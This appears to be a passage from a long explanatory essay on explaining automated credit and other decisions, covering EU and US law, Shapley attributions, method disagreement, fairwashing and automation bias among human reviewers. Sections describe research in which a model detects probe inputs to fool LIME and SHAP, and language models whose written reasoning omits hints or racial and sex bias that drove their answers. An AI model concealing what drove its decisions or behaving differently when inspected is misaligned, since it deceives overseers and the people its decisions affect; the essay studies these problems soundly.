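Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and significantly affect them. Exceptions include decisions that a contract requires or that the person has explicitly agreed to, but in those cases they can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the result. Article 15(1)(h) entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

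Credit agencies and lenders had a possible way round both articles. The agency could argue that it only calculated a score and that the lender made the decision, while the lender could say it did not know how the score was produced. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) rejected the agency's argument in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a case about the German agency SCHUFA. According to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023), this was the Court's first chance to interpret Article 22. The Court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it, as quoted in Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*. Article 22 therefore binds the agency as well as the lender, as Boardman explains in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions*.

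In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court described what people should be told. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her credit as too poor. When she asked how the assessment worked, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data about her equal weight. The score it showed her indicated very good credit. The Vienna court hearing her case saw clear signs that this information was false, since the real assessment had found her unable to afford €10 a month.

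The CJEU held that CK was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. Dun & Bradstreet could not meet this requirement by handing over a formula or describing every step, because neither would be concise and intelligible. It also could not argue that the system was too complex to explain. If the real assessment differed from the one CK saw, the company had to explain the difference. A company that claims trade secrecy must give the disputed information to a regulator or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the applicant's.

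The words "actually applied" mean that the explanation must by law be faithful, but the judgment leaves people like CK with little means of checking whether it is. An expert in Vienna had wanted her to receive the formula, her value for each factor, and a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could verify what the company told her. The CJEU did not make any of this a general requirement. A regulator or court can check on her behalf, but only if she is suspicious enough to complain. CK complained because her explanation contradicted the refusal. A false explanation consistent with the refusal would have been much harder to notice.

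Both GDPR rights are also limited to decisions made solely by machines. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers any significant decision that a deployer takes "on the basis of the output" of certain high-risk systems, so a bank cannot avoid the rule by having an employee sign the refusal. It entitles the affected person to clear and meaningful explanations of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The Act's list of high-risk uses, Annex III, includes credit scoring.

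Whether anyone can use this right yet is debatable. Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, and the AI Omnibus, an amendment that came into force on 27 July, did not change that date. FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) confirms that the Act's general application began in August as planned. But the amendment (Council of the EU, 2026) postponed the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk until 2 December 2027, along with most of the duties described in White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. So although Article 86 formally applies, a bank can argue that no credit model legally counts as high-risk until that date.

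The Act also exempts some older systems. If a high-risk system is already in use when the classification rules start, the Act will cover it only if its design later changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. A private bank that installed a credit model in November 2027 and didn't significantly change its design afterward might never owe anyone an explanation under Article 86, though it would still have duties under the GDPR.

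### What American law requires

American lenders must give reasons even when a person made the decision. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender has 30 days after receiving a completed application to send a written refusal. The notice must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to ask for them. Cohen notes in *Lenders that turn down a credit application must say so* that a lender can't just say the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score, and that the reasons must be factors the lender actually considered or scored.

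Lawyers interpret the requirement to give accurate reasons strictly. In July 2026 a bank asked the ABA Banking Journal's *Compliance question of the month* (2026) how to word a refusal to a non-permanent resident with a strong credit score and a steady income. The bank had turned him down because it could not tell whether the income would continue. The journal answered that "insufficient income" would be inaccurate, because his income was sufficient, and that "immigration status" would also be wrong if that was not the reason. Someone in the bank's underwriting department knew the real reason, but if a neural network had made the decision, possibly nobody would.

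The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for the regulation, used to address this case directly. The CFPB (2022) confirmed that lenders must give specific reasons even if they rely on complex algorithms, and the CFPB (2023) added that they may not choose reasons from its sample checklist that do not reflect the real ones. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists the 2022 circular as withdrawn on 12 May 2025, and WBK's *Federal Regulatory Developments* reports that the agency withdrew multiple items on refusals by AI. The regulation itself still requires lenders to give specific reasons.

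Those reasons matter more now that Regulation B has lost its "effects test", which let an applicant challenge a neutral-looking criterion because it hit one group harder. A CFPB rule removed the test from 21 July 2026, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*. Advocacy groups have sued, but National Law Review's *ECOA's Safe Harbor* reports that the court did not suspend the rule in the meantime. For now, an applicant who relies on the regulation can no longer point only to unequal results. She needs to know why the bank refused her, and often her only evidence is the bank's letter.

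From 1 January 2027, Colorado will require banks to disclose that they used AI, show refused customers all the data it used, and let them correct errors, according to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026). The state's new rules also cover loan servicing and debt collection, according to *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (PYMNTS, 2026). The right to correct errors would help someone whose file contains another person's bankruptcy, but the rules do less for someone whose file is accurate, because a list of 200 facts doesn't show which of them led to the refusal. Better Markets, a watchdog group, complains that a federal bank regulator's new AI guidance doesn't address refusals without clear reasons, according to *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (NJTODAY.NEWS, 2026).

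### How software divides a score among its inputs

A bank that wants reasons from a complicated credit model often uses feature attribution, which gives each input a share of the credit or blame for the output. (In this literature a "feature" is an input such as income, not a pattern in the activations.) The best-known version uses a formula that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide winnings among players who had cooperated. Input *i* receives

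*φᵢ* = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*) ]

Here *n* is the number of inputs, and the sum runs over every set *S* of inputs that leaves out *i*. *v*(*S*) is the model's average output when only the inputs in *S* are known. The second bracket is the change in that average when input *i* is known too. The first bracket is a weight, equal to the chance that exactly the inputs in *S* come before *i* if all the inputs are put in random order. The shares add up to the difference between this applicant's output and the average output. With 20 inputs there are more than a million sets to consider, so software such as SHAP usually estimates the shares from a sample.

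The difficulty is in *v*(*S*), because a model that takes 20 inputs can't run on three. The software has two standard ways to fill in the other 17. It can take the values from applicants chosen at random, or only from applicants who match this one on the three known inputs.

Suppose a bank's model outputs 1 for a refusal and 0 for an approval. It uses only *x*₁, which is 1 if the applicant has no credit history in the country. The bank also records *x*₂, a proxy for ethnicity, which is 1 if she applied in a language other than English. Half of this bank's applicants are (0, 0) and the other half are (1, 1), so the two values always match. The applicant is (1, 1), so the model outputs 1 and she is refused.

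| Inputs the software knows | *v* if it fills gaps from random applicants | *v* if it fills gaps from matching applicants |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| *x*₁ only | 1 | 1 |
| *x*₂ only | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The two columns differ only in the third row. A random applicant has an even chance of lacking a credit history, but everyone who applied in another language lacks one. With two inputs, the formula for the language input becomes

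*φ*₂ = ½ [ *v*(*x*₂) − *v*(none) ] + ½ [ *v*(both) − *v*(*x*₁) ]

For her language, the first method gives ½(0.5 − 0.5) + ½(1 − 1) = 0, and the second gives ½(1 − 0.5) + ½(1 − 1) = 0.25. For her credit history, the first gives 0.5 and the second gives 0.25. So her language had no influence on the refusal according to the first method, but mattered as much as her credit history according to the second.

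Neither contains an arithmetic error. The first method shows which inputs the model uses, and it doesn't use *x*₂. The second shows how much each input reveals about the outcome, and here either one alone is enough to determine it. A bank could fairly object to the second method, because the bank would be blamed for using information that its model doesn't use.

But the first method is easy to exploit. A second model that reads only *x*₂ would refuse exactly the same people, yet the method would give language 0.5 and credit history 0. A bank with that model could replace it with the original one and get an explanation that gives language no weight, without changing a single decision. That explanation would also hide the fact that credit history, which always matches language, is just as good a proxy for ethnicity.

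Real inputs seldom match perfectly, so the two methods usually differ by less than this, but the problem still matters in practice. The Federal Reserve warned in November 2026 that the rent and employment records lenders use can serve as proxies for unfair lending, according to PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026).

### How often the methods disagree

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) compared six attribution methods on real data. The six were a version of SHAP; LIME, which fits a simple model to the original's outputs on altered versions of a case; and four methods that calculate how the output would change if each input rose slightly. One test applied them to a neural network that had learned to reproduce COMPAS risk scores from seven facts about a defendant. In ten of the 15 possible pairs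 of methods, the two methods ranked the seven facts in roughly opposite orders for at least some defendants.

One of their measures overstates agreement. It counts the inputs that two methods' top-five lists share, but with only seven inputs to choose from, two random lists would share about 71 per cent of their entries on average. The order of the inputs and the direction of their effects are more informative, and the methods agreed less on those. They disagreed more on a credit dataset with 20 inputs, and more still on a model that sorted news articles by topic. For that model, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than one in ten of the most important words.

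Of 25 data scientists interviewed, 21 said they had often met disagreements between explanations at work. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against refusal in another. In 86 per cent of responses to a separate survey, people said they either settled disagreements by an arbitrary rule, such as trusting a favourite method, or did not know how to settle them.

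This doesn't prove that most attributions are false, since two methods may measure different things, as in the example of the two inputs. But an applicant who reads "main reason: short credit history" can't tell what the bank's method measured. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that different methods produce matching attributions for them. Banks would then not have to choose between conflicting attributions, but matching attributions can still be misleading.

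### Explanations that someone wants to mislead

In 2020 Dylan Slack and colleagues showed that a model could discriminate by race and still get harmless-looking explanations from LIME and SHAP. Both methods test the model on invented variations of a real case, many of them unrealistic, such as a 19-year-old with 30 years of work experience. Slack's team built a model that first classified each case as real or invented, then used race to decide the real cases and an innocuous input to decide the invented ones. Because LIME and SHAP relied on the invented cases, they reported the innocuous input as the basis for the model's decisions.

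Someone can also give a misleading explanation without changing the model. *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* studies unfair models paired with simpler, fairer-looking models that supposedly explain them. The misleading explanations still worked for people whose cases were not used to build them, and the technique carried over from one unfair model to another. The paper concludes that fairwashing will be difficult to detect in practice.

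A bank that did either of these things would be committing fraud, and an examiner with the model and the bank's real applications would have a good chance of catching the first. Sebastian Bordt and colleagues made a more worrying argument in 2022, because it applies even to banks that don't lie. They consider cases where the person giving an explanation and the person receiving it have opposing interests, as a bank and a rejected applicant often do. The bank picks the method, its settings and the applicants it uses for comparison. There is usually no agreed right answer to compare the result with, so nobody can prove that the bank picked wrongly. An examiner with enough access to check the explanation could test the model directly and would not need the explanation.

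The last step is convincing about examiners but doesn't help applicants, who will never get that access. A regulator could take away most of the bank's freedom to choose a convenient result by prescribing one method and one comparison group. But the regulator would then have to decide whether the language input in the example should get 0 or 0.25. That depends on what should count as discrimination, a decision that can't be made by formula.

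### Whether people can spot discrimination in an explanation

Even a true explanation protects people from discrimination only if they can recognise the discrimination from it. In *Discrimination Exposed?*, Skirzynski, Danks and Ustun (2025) treat whether explanations reliably allow this as a question that needs testing, and other experiments suggest that it does.

*The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) compared models that used a protected characteristic directly with models that used a proxy for it. Explanations helped people recognise unfairness in the direct case but made no significant difference in the proxy case. This is discouraging because a bank that wants to stay within the law will have removed sex and ethnicity from its inputs, so any remaining discrimination will mostly work through proxies.

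Education matters as well. *Some Critical and Ethical Perspectives on the Empirical Turn of AI Interpretability* (2021) describes an experiment in which people received decisions with explanations, and some of the decisions were sexist. Among participants with higher education, 78 per cent complained when the decisions were sexist and 47 per cent when they were not. Among the rest, the figures were 36 and 32 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The paper cautions that this doesn't mean the less educated participants were less sensitive to sexism. They criticised the system more often on other grounds. But a right that works mainly for graduates would have done little for the applicants Kyle Behm was competing with.

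Longer explanations may make matters worse. In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (2026), participants made predictions with help from a model. Those who saw the most explanatory material followed the model 82.6 per cent of the time, compared with 69.5 per cent for everyone else. When they got an answer wrong, they had followed the model in 89.3 per cent of cases, compared with 75.3 per cent for the others. They also trusted it more than people who saw the least. The study had fewer than a hundred participants, and they were using a model, not appealing against one.

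A bank might not avoid these problems by choosing the explanation method that scores best for faithfulness. Researchers measure faithfulness by, for example, deleting the words an explanation marks as important and checking how much the output changes. *Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (2025) applied such tests to models that detect hate speech and found no clear link between an explanation's faithfulness score and its ability to reveal racial bias. Some methods that scored better for faithfulness were consistently worse at exposing bias.

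### When a language model explains itself

If the bank uses a language model to read applications, it can ask the model for its reasons. The answer will be fluent and specific, and will probably look more like a loan officer's explanation than a table of Shapley values would. The model may also write out its reasoning before it gives a decision, which seems better than explaining the decision afterwards.

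Researchers test whether a model's written reasoning is honest by asking it a question, then asking again with a hint added, such as a note that a Stanford professor favours answer C. If the model switches to C, the hint almost certainly caused the switch, and an honest account would mention it. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran this test on two reasoning models in 2025. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it had used only 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 39 per cent. The misleading accounts tended to be longer than the honest ones, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

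In the same year, Adam Karvonen and Sam Marks tested a situation closer to the bank's. They gave language models realistic hiring tasks and changed only the details that indicated a candidate's race or sex. Interview rates differed by up to 12 per cent, but the models' written reasoning contained no sign that race or sex had played a part, so a rejected candidate could not have found this out by reading it.

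METR, which evaluates AI models, argued in 2025 that hints like Chen's are too easy, because a model can adopt a professor's answer without working anything out. When METR made the hint so complicated that a model had to reason in writing to use it, the reasoning nearly always revealed the hint. This is reassuring for someone monitoring an agent for elaborate plots, such as planning a break-in. It doesn't help the loan applicant much, because a model doesn't need to write anything down to react to a foreign-sounding name.

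Developers have since replaced all of these models, so the 2025 percentages are weak evidence of today's rates. Written reasoning has probably become less informative, because newer models such as Claude Mythos 5.2 can do more without it. METR's reassurance applies only to problems that a model has to work through in writing, and each new generation has fewer of those.

A bank should therefore treat a language model's stated reasons as an informed but unreliable guess about how the model reached its decision. If the stated reason is gaps in the applicant's employment, the bank can test it by removing the gaps from the file and running the model again, several times if the answers vary. If the refusals continue, the bank shouldn't give employment gaps as the main reason in its letter to the applicant.

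### Reasons that people can act on

That test produces a different kind of explanation, which may be the most useful one a bank can give. A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have led to another result. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell argued for it in 2017 on the ground that people can understand, contest and act on such statements without anybody opening the black box. For an applicant with data *x*, the software looks for the nearest *x*′ that the model would approve:

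minimise distance(*x*, *x*′), subject to model(*x*′) = approve

Suppose a bank approves anyone who scores at least 35, where the score is income minus half of debts, both in thousands of euros. An applicant who earns €40,000 and owes €20,000 scores 40 − 10 = 30. She would have reached 35 with an income of €45,000, or with debts of €10,000. The bank can confirm both statements by running the model again, even if the model is a neural network with a billion weights. She learns what to aim for without the bank revealing its formula.

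The CJEU seems to favour this approach. In CK's case, it suggested that the Vienna court could accept an explanation of how far different personal data would have changed the result. Such an explanation fits the CJEU's insistence on the procedure "actually applied", since a tested counterfactual is at least a true statement about the system that refused her, whereas an attribution may not be true in any sense she would recognise.

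If a bank tells a loan applicant that she would have been approved with €10,000 less debt, that is true only of the version of the model that rejected her. If she spends a year paying off the €10,000 and the bank has changed its model by then, she may still be refused. Paying the debt out of her savings may also lower another of the model's inputs, so even the same model could refuse her. A bank could solve the first problem by promising to honour such explanations for a fixed period, and a regulator could reasonably require it to.

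The bank also chooses which counterfactual to send. Which one is nearest depends on how the software compares €5,000 of income with €10,000 of debt, so two honest banks could give the same applicant different advice. It would help to give her several counterfactuals and to let her ask her own questions. CK might have asked whether she would have got the contract at a different address, and if the answer was yes, she would have had evidence to take to a regulator.

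Even this would not have helped the applicant with no credit history. If she asked whether she would have been approved had she applied in English, the bank could truthfully say no, because its model does not use the language of an application as an input. It could also truthfully say that she would have been approved with a credit history in the country. Following that advice might well get her a loan in two years. But she could not learn from it that everyone the model refuses applied in a language other than English, because only someone who can compare her refusal with all the others could see that pattern.

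## Whether human reviewers can catch a system's errors

The bank's staff can see far more than a rejected applicant can, and many laws, including the GDPR with its right to human intervention, rely on people in their position to notice when a model goes wrong. Lawmakers have good reasons to put a person between an opaque system and its effects. That person may spot a mistake, make an exception that no designer thought of, or listen to an applicant who disagrees. Human review also makes a named person answerable for the decision.

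*Article 14* of the EU's AI Act, as published by the European Commission, requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, watch for anomalies, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and halt the system with a stop button or similar control. Developers must also enable them to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system's recommendations. If a system identifies someone remotely by their face or other biometric data, at least two qualified people must separately confirm the match before the deployer acts on it, though the law can exempt police and border authorities. For credit models, these duties start in December 2027.

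People can be aware of automation bias and still be subject to it. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines the legal consequences of the Act's awareness requirement and of dividing responsibility for the bias between developers and deployers. The division matters because the developer of a lending system can put a warning on the screen, but only the bank using it decides how many files each loan officer has to clear in a day.

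### What a reviewer needs

A loan officer who checks the model's refusals needs information that didn't come from the model. If she reads only its summary of an application, she can't notice a payslip that the summary left out. She also needs time. If she has to clear 200 refusals in an eight-hour day, she has less than two and a half minutes for each. And she needs the authority to reverse a refusal without getting into trouble for it.

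Human reviewers can catch only errors that a person can recognise. Someone reviewing a loan application can find a misread income by comparing it with the payslip, but she can't know whether the model is wrong to predict that the applicant will default, because it hasn't happened yet. She also can't spot a pattern of discrimination by reading files one at a time.

### Experiments with wrong advice

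Researchers can measure automation bias by counting how often people abandon a right answer for a system's wrong one. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, explains that this measure separates the effect of bad advice from other errors of judgement. It also reports that the evidence on time pressure is mixed, so giving reviewers more time may not be enough.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a well-known experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which found that suggestions attributed to AI had a very large effect on how radiologists read mammograms. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, so that the radiologists would trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

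| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced radiologists resisted the wrong suggestions best, but they still got more than half of these mammograms wrong. However, the researchers had made up the suggestions, and a hospital would be unlikely to keep a product that was wrong 30 per cent of the time. Rarer errors would do less damage overall, but radiologists might also be less alert to them.

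Experience gave more protection against the AI's errors in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, where nine readers each looked at 20 brain scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers rated 63 per cent as unremarkable without AI, but only 23 per cent with it. The share didn't change for the very experienced readers, though there were only three of them.

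Training people to use AI critically doesn't seem to ensure that they catch its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate a model's output. They diagnosed six written cases and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT's recommendations. Doctors given the original recommendations scored 84.9 per cent on average, while those given recommendations with errors planted in three of the six cases scored 73.3 per cent. No group worked without ChatGPT, so the trial can't show whether flawed advice was worse than none.

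Evidence from public administration is less alarming. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc reported in 2023 that, in experiments in the Netherlands, neither members of the public nor civil servants followed an algorithm's advice more than the same advice from a human expert. The civil servants may have been unusually wary, because they took part shortly after a scandal in which the tax authority, relying partly on an algorithm, had wrongly accused thousands of parents of benefit fraud. But the experiments tested whether people defer more to algorithms than to human experts, and a caseworker who defers equally to both may still let many errors through.

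Some evidence from real clinics is also reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared notes by doctors who had received a chatbot's assessment of their patients with notes by doctors who hadn't. A classifier could barely distinguish the two sets, which suggests that the doctors weren't simply copying the chatbot's assessment. The comparison doesn't show what they would have done with a wrong one.

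### Whether explanations help reviewers

An explanation that does not faithfully describe how a model works could still help a reviewer if it gives her something to check. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises earlier research in which explanations sometimes increased reliance on wrong advice, but reduced it when checking the answer was easy compared with doing the whole task. For example, a loan officer can check "Income too low: see the payslip on page 3" in seconds, but "The applicant's overall profile indicates elevated risk" leaves her to assess the application from scratch.

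Pictures that highlight what an image model relied on often do little to help reviewers catch its errors. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reviews a study of 35 neurosurgeons in which AI predictions raised accuracy on brain scans from 82.5 to 87.7 per cent. Adding a highlighted image raised it only to 88.5 per cent, and this further gain could easily be due to chance. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which a systematically biased model made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not eliminate the effect.

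Some forms of written explanation from language models have produced better results. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 101 American radiologists diagnosed 20 cases each. Some worked alone, and the others saw GPT-4's diagnosis with no real explanation, with a list of five possible diagnoses, or with step-by-step reasoning. The radiologists who saw the reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those who worked alone. The list did not significantly improve accuracy. Radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis between 63 and 80 per cent of the time when it was at the top of the list, compared with about 30 per cent when it came with step-by-step reasoning.

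Doctors often compare several possible diagnoses to avoid settling on one too soon, so it is surprising that the list made them more likely to follow a wrong one. But GPT-4 got only a handful of the 20 cases wrong, and which ones depended on the format. It was also right more often when it reasoned step by step, so some of that format's benefit may have come from better advice. The benefit remained when the researchers adjusted for this statistically, but not when they looked only at cases where every format was equally right or equally wrong.

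Citations also let people check a system's advice. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology doctors answered multiple-choice questions alone, then saw a language model's answer with its sources and could change their own. Over 736 decisions, accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. The doctors corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right ones to wrong ones.

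When the model was wrong and the doctor had been right, doctors who thought none of the sources supported the model's answer kept their own in 23 of 25 cases. Those who thought at least one source supported it kept theirs in only 8 of 23. These numbers are small, and the citations may not have caused the whole difference, since a plausible wrong answer is likely to attract both a favourable rating and agreement. *Trusting the Tool* reports that people rely less on bad advice if they have to decide before seeing it. These doctors had decided first, but they still usually abandoned their correct answer when they thought a source supported the model's.

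The study's counts also imply that the model's answers were correct in 644 of the 736 cases, or 87.5 per cent. The doctors answered these questions more accurately with the model than without it, but less accurately than the model alone. *AI Consilium* describes randomised trials from 2024 to 2026 in which doctors working with a language model likewise did not automatically outperform the model alone. Test questions leave out much of what doctors do, such as noticing that a patient looks worse than the notes suggest. Still, a deployer can't assume that adding a reviewer makes a system more accurate.

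### What override rates reveal

Deployers rarely know how many errors their reviewers miss, but they can easily count how often reviewers overrule the system. In 2014 Poland began sorting unemployed people into three profiles, using a score based on 24 pieces of information. The profile determined what help they could get, and the roughly 30 per cent of people in the third profile were offered little in practice. Clerks could change the assigned profile, but according to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, early statistics indicated that they did so in just under one case in 100.

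This sounds like a rubber stamp, but a low rate is also what one would see if the system hardly ever made mistakes. The rate depends on three things:

override rate = *e* × *c* + (1 − *e*) × *f*

The override rate, the share of all outputs that reviewers overrule, is *ec* + (1 − *e*)*f*, where *e* is the share of outputs that are wrong, *c* is the share of wrong outputs that reviewers overrule, and *f* is the share of correct outputs that they overrule by mistake. Suppose reviewers never overruled a correct output. An override rate of 1 per cent would then mean that they caught every error if 1 per cent of outputs were wrong, but only one error in ten if 10 per cent were wrong.

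Other evidence makes the second possibility more likely in Poland. Clerks mostly lacked the time to consider cases in detail, and they worried about what their supervisors would do if someone later questioned an override. The state audit office found that the system was ineffective and could lead to discrimination, and 44 per cent of local job centres called profiling useless in their daily work. Some offices, however, treated the score as only one part of their assessment. The Constitutional Court ruled against the system in 2018 because the government, rather than parliament, had decided what data the system could use. The government then moved to abolish it by December 2019. Clerks could correct individual profiles throughout, but the system ended only after auditors, campaigners and judges intervened.

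A dispute over nH Predict also concerns the authority of reviewers. The tool, from the American insurer UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth, estimates how much care older patients will need after leaving hospital. In 2023 the families of two patients who had died sued, alleging UnitedHealth used the tool to override doctors and deny care. A spokesperson for Optum, which is also part of UnitedHealth, has said the tool is only a guide and that coverage decisions follow the terms of the patient's plan and the criteria of Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, according to Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*.

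According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*, the health news site STAT reported that managers had set staff a goal of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1 per cent of the days the algorithm projected. For a projected stay of 20 days, that is a margin of less than five hours. If the goal applied to the average stay, an employee could give one patient an extra week only by shortening other patients' stays. Either way, the target would have left staff little freedom to disagree with the algorithm, even if their job descriptions allowed it.

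The plaintiffs also allege that patients who appeal win more than 90 per cent of the time, and that only about 0.2 per cent of patients appeal. If both figures are right, almost nobody outside the company has checked the other denials. The share of all denials that are wrong may be lower than 90 per cent, because people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal.

No court has yet decided whether the allegations are true. In March 2026 a judge at least partly granted the plaintiffs' requests for documents in six of seven categories, according to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. Those documents may show how often staff departed from the tool's projections and what happened to them when they did. The *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (US District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2026) then gave the plaintiffs until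 14 September to submit expert evidence on whether the case should proceed as a class action. In August, the plaintiffs opposed UnitedHealth's attempt to add a new defence (*Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend*, 2026).

### False security and misplaced blame

Ben Green argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) that requiring human review can be worse than useless. He writes that the vast majority of research suggests people cannot reliably oversee algorithms. In his view, agencies that assume otherwise will feel safe adopting flawed systems, and the vendors and policymakers responsible will face less accountability for the harm. The Wisconsin judgment on Eric Loomis's sentence is open to this criticism, because the justices relied on written warnings about COMPAS scores without asking for evidence that the warnings lead judges to give the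 scores less weight.

Green's argument is strongest where an agency uses the reviewer to excuse a system it could not otherwise defend. It is weaker where the system is good and the reviewer handles cases it can't, and newer medical experiments have had more mixed results than the research he had in 2021. But he is right that an agency relying on human reviewers should have to show that they catch errors. A welfare office, for example, should be able to say how many errors its caseworkers catch.

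A reviewer who misses an error may also be the easiest person to blame for it. Madeleine Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, calls this position a moral crumple zone. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human takes the blame, even if she had little control, and this protects the technology and the company behind it. Elish worries that the wrong person will be blamed for a harm, while philosophers who write about responsibility gaps worry that nobody will deserve the blame.

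On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across the road. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the software had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. It classified her at different moments as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and its designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own software was driving, and had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. The remaining operator, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking down at a phone.

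In 2019, prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. In 2020 they charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and the judge gave her three years of supervised probation.

Vasquez fits Elish's idea only partly, because she could have braked if she had been watching the road. The investigators named her inattention as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor safety practices among the contributing factors. But Uber had asked her to watch a machine that nearly always works and react within seconds when it doesn't, which people are known to do badly. The criminal case dealt with her failure but not with Uber's decisions to remove the second operator and the emergency braking.

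### Review that is aimed and measured

Deployers still have reason to use human reviewers. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI found that adding a reviewer at the end of a process, or at every step, does not automatically improve outcomes. It recommended assigning people to tasks that are highly uncertain, depend heavily on context, involve ethical judgement or can't yet be checked automatically.

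Suppose the bank's model decides 1,000 applications a day and gets 50 wrong, and one loan officer has eight hours to review them. If she looks at all of them, she has 29 seconds for each and might catch one error in ten, or five. Now suppose the 200 applications closest to the cut-off contain 30 of the errors. If she reviews only those, she has nearly two and a half minutes for each. If she catches half of those 30 errors, she catches 15, three times as many as before.

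The other 20 errors go through unreviewed because the model scored those applications far from the cut-off, just as the hospital's model ranked the pregnant woman near the bottom of the list. The bank should therefore have the loan officer also check some of the remaining applications at random, even though this leaves her less time for the borderline ones.

Oversight can be measured for some kinds of error, which partly answers the Panel's complaint that it is not yet a measurable requirement. Airport security software inserts images of fake weapons into X-rays of real bags, and managers count how many the screeners find. A bank could do the same with invented applications in which the model has misread an income. If loan officers caught 40 of 50, the bank could report a catch rate of 80 per cent, give or take about 11 points, and a regulator could set a minimum. This works only for errors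 that somebody thought to plant and that a person could recognise, so it would not measure how well loan officers spot a wrong forecast.

Utah has begun to reduce human review of AI prescribing in stages. Its first pilot lets an AI system from Doctronic renew prescriptions for 192 drugs for chronic conditions. Doctors check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before the system can act alone, and about 10 per cent at random after that, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. In October 2026 the state started a second pilot, in which an AI system from Nolla Health issues new prescriptions for acne from a short list of creams and other topical treatments. Becker's Hospital Review reported in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026) that a doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made for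 the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

If the doctors find no errors among the first 100 patients, the upper bound on the error rate is about 3 per cent, by the same calculation used for the bank's clean tests. If they find none among the first 500, it falls to 0.6 per cent. These stages can therefore detect a common fault but may easily miss a rare one. A mistake that affects one patient in 1,000 has only a 39 per cent chance of occurring among the first 500.

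The bounds also hold only if the doctors recognise every error. If they catch only half, 500 reviews with no errors found are compatible with an error rate of up to 1.2 per cent. Some errors may be impossible to catch from the record. If a patient misunderstands a question about pregnancy and gives the wrong answer, the prescription can look sensible to a doctor who reads it later.

Random checks are good at finding a persistent fault but poor at protecting any particular patient. Suppose the renewal system makes five dangerous mistakes a month and doctors check a random tenth of its prescriptions. The chance that at least one mistake is in the sample is 41 per cent in the first month and 96 per cent over six months. If the doctors recognise half of the mistakes they see, the chance that they catch at least one in six months is 79 per cent. By then 30 patients have received a dangerous prescription,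 and nobody has checked about 27 of those prescriptions.

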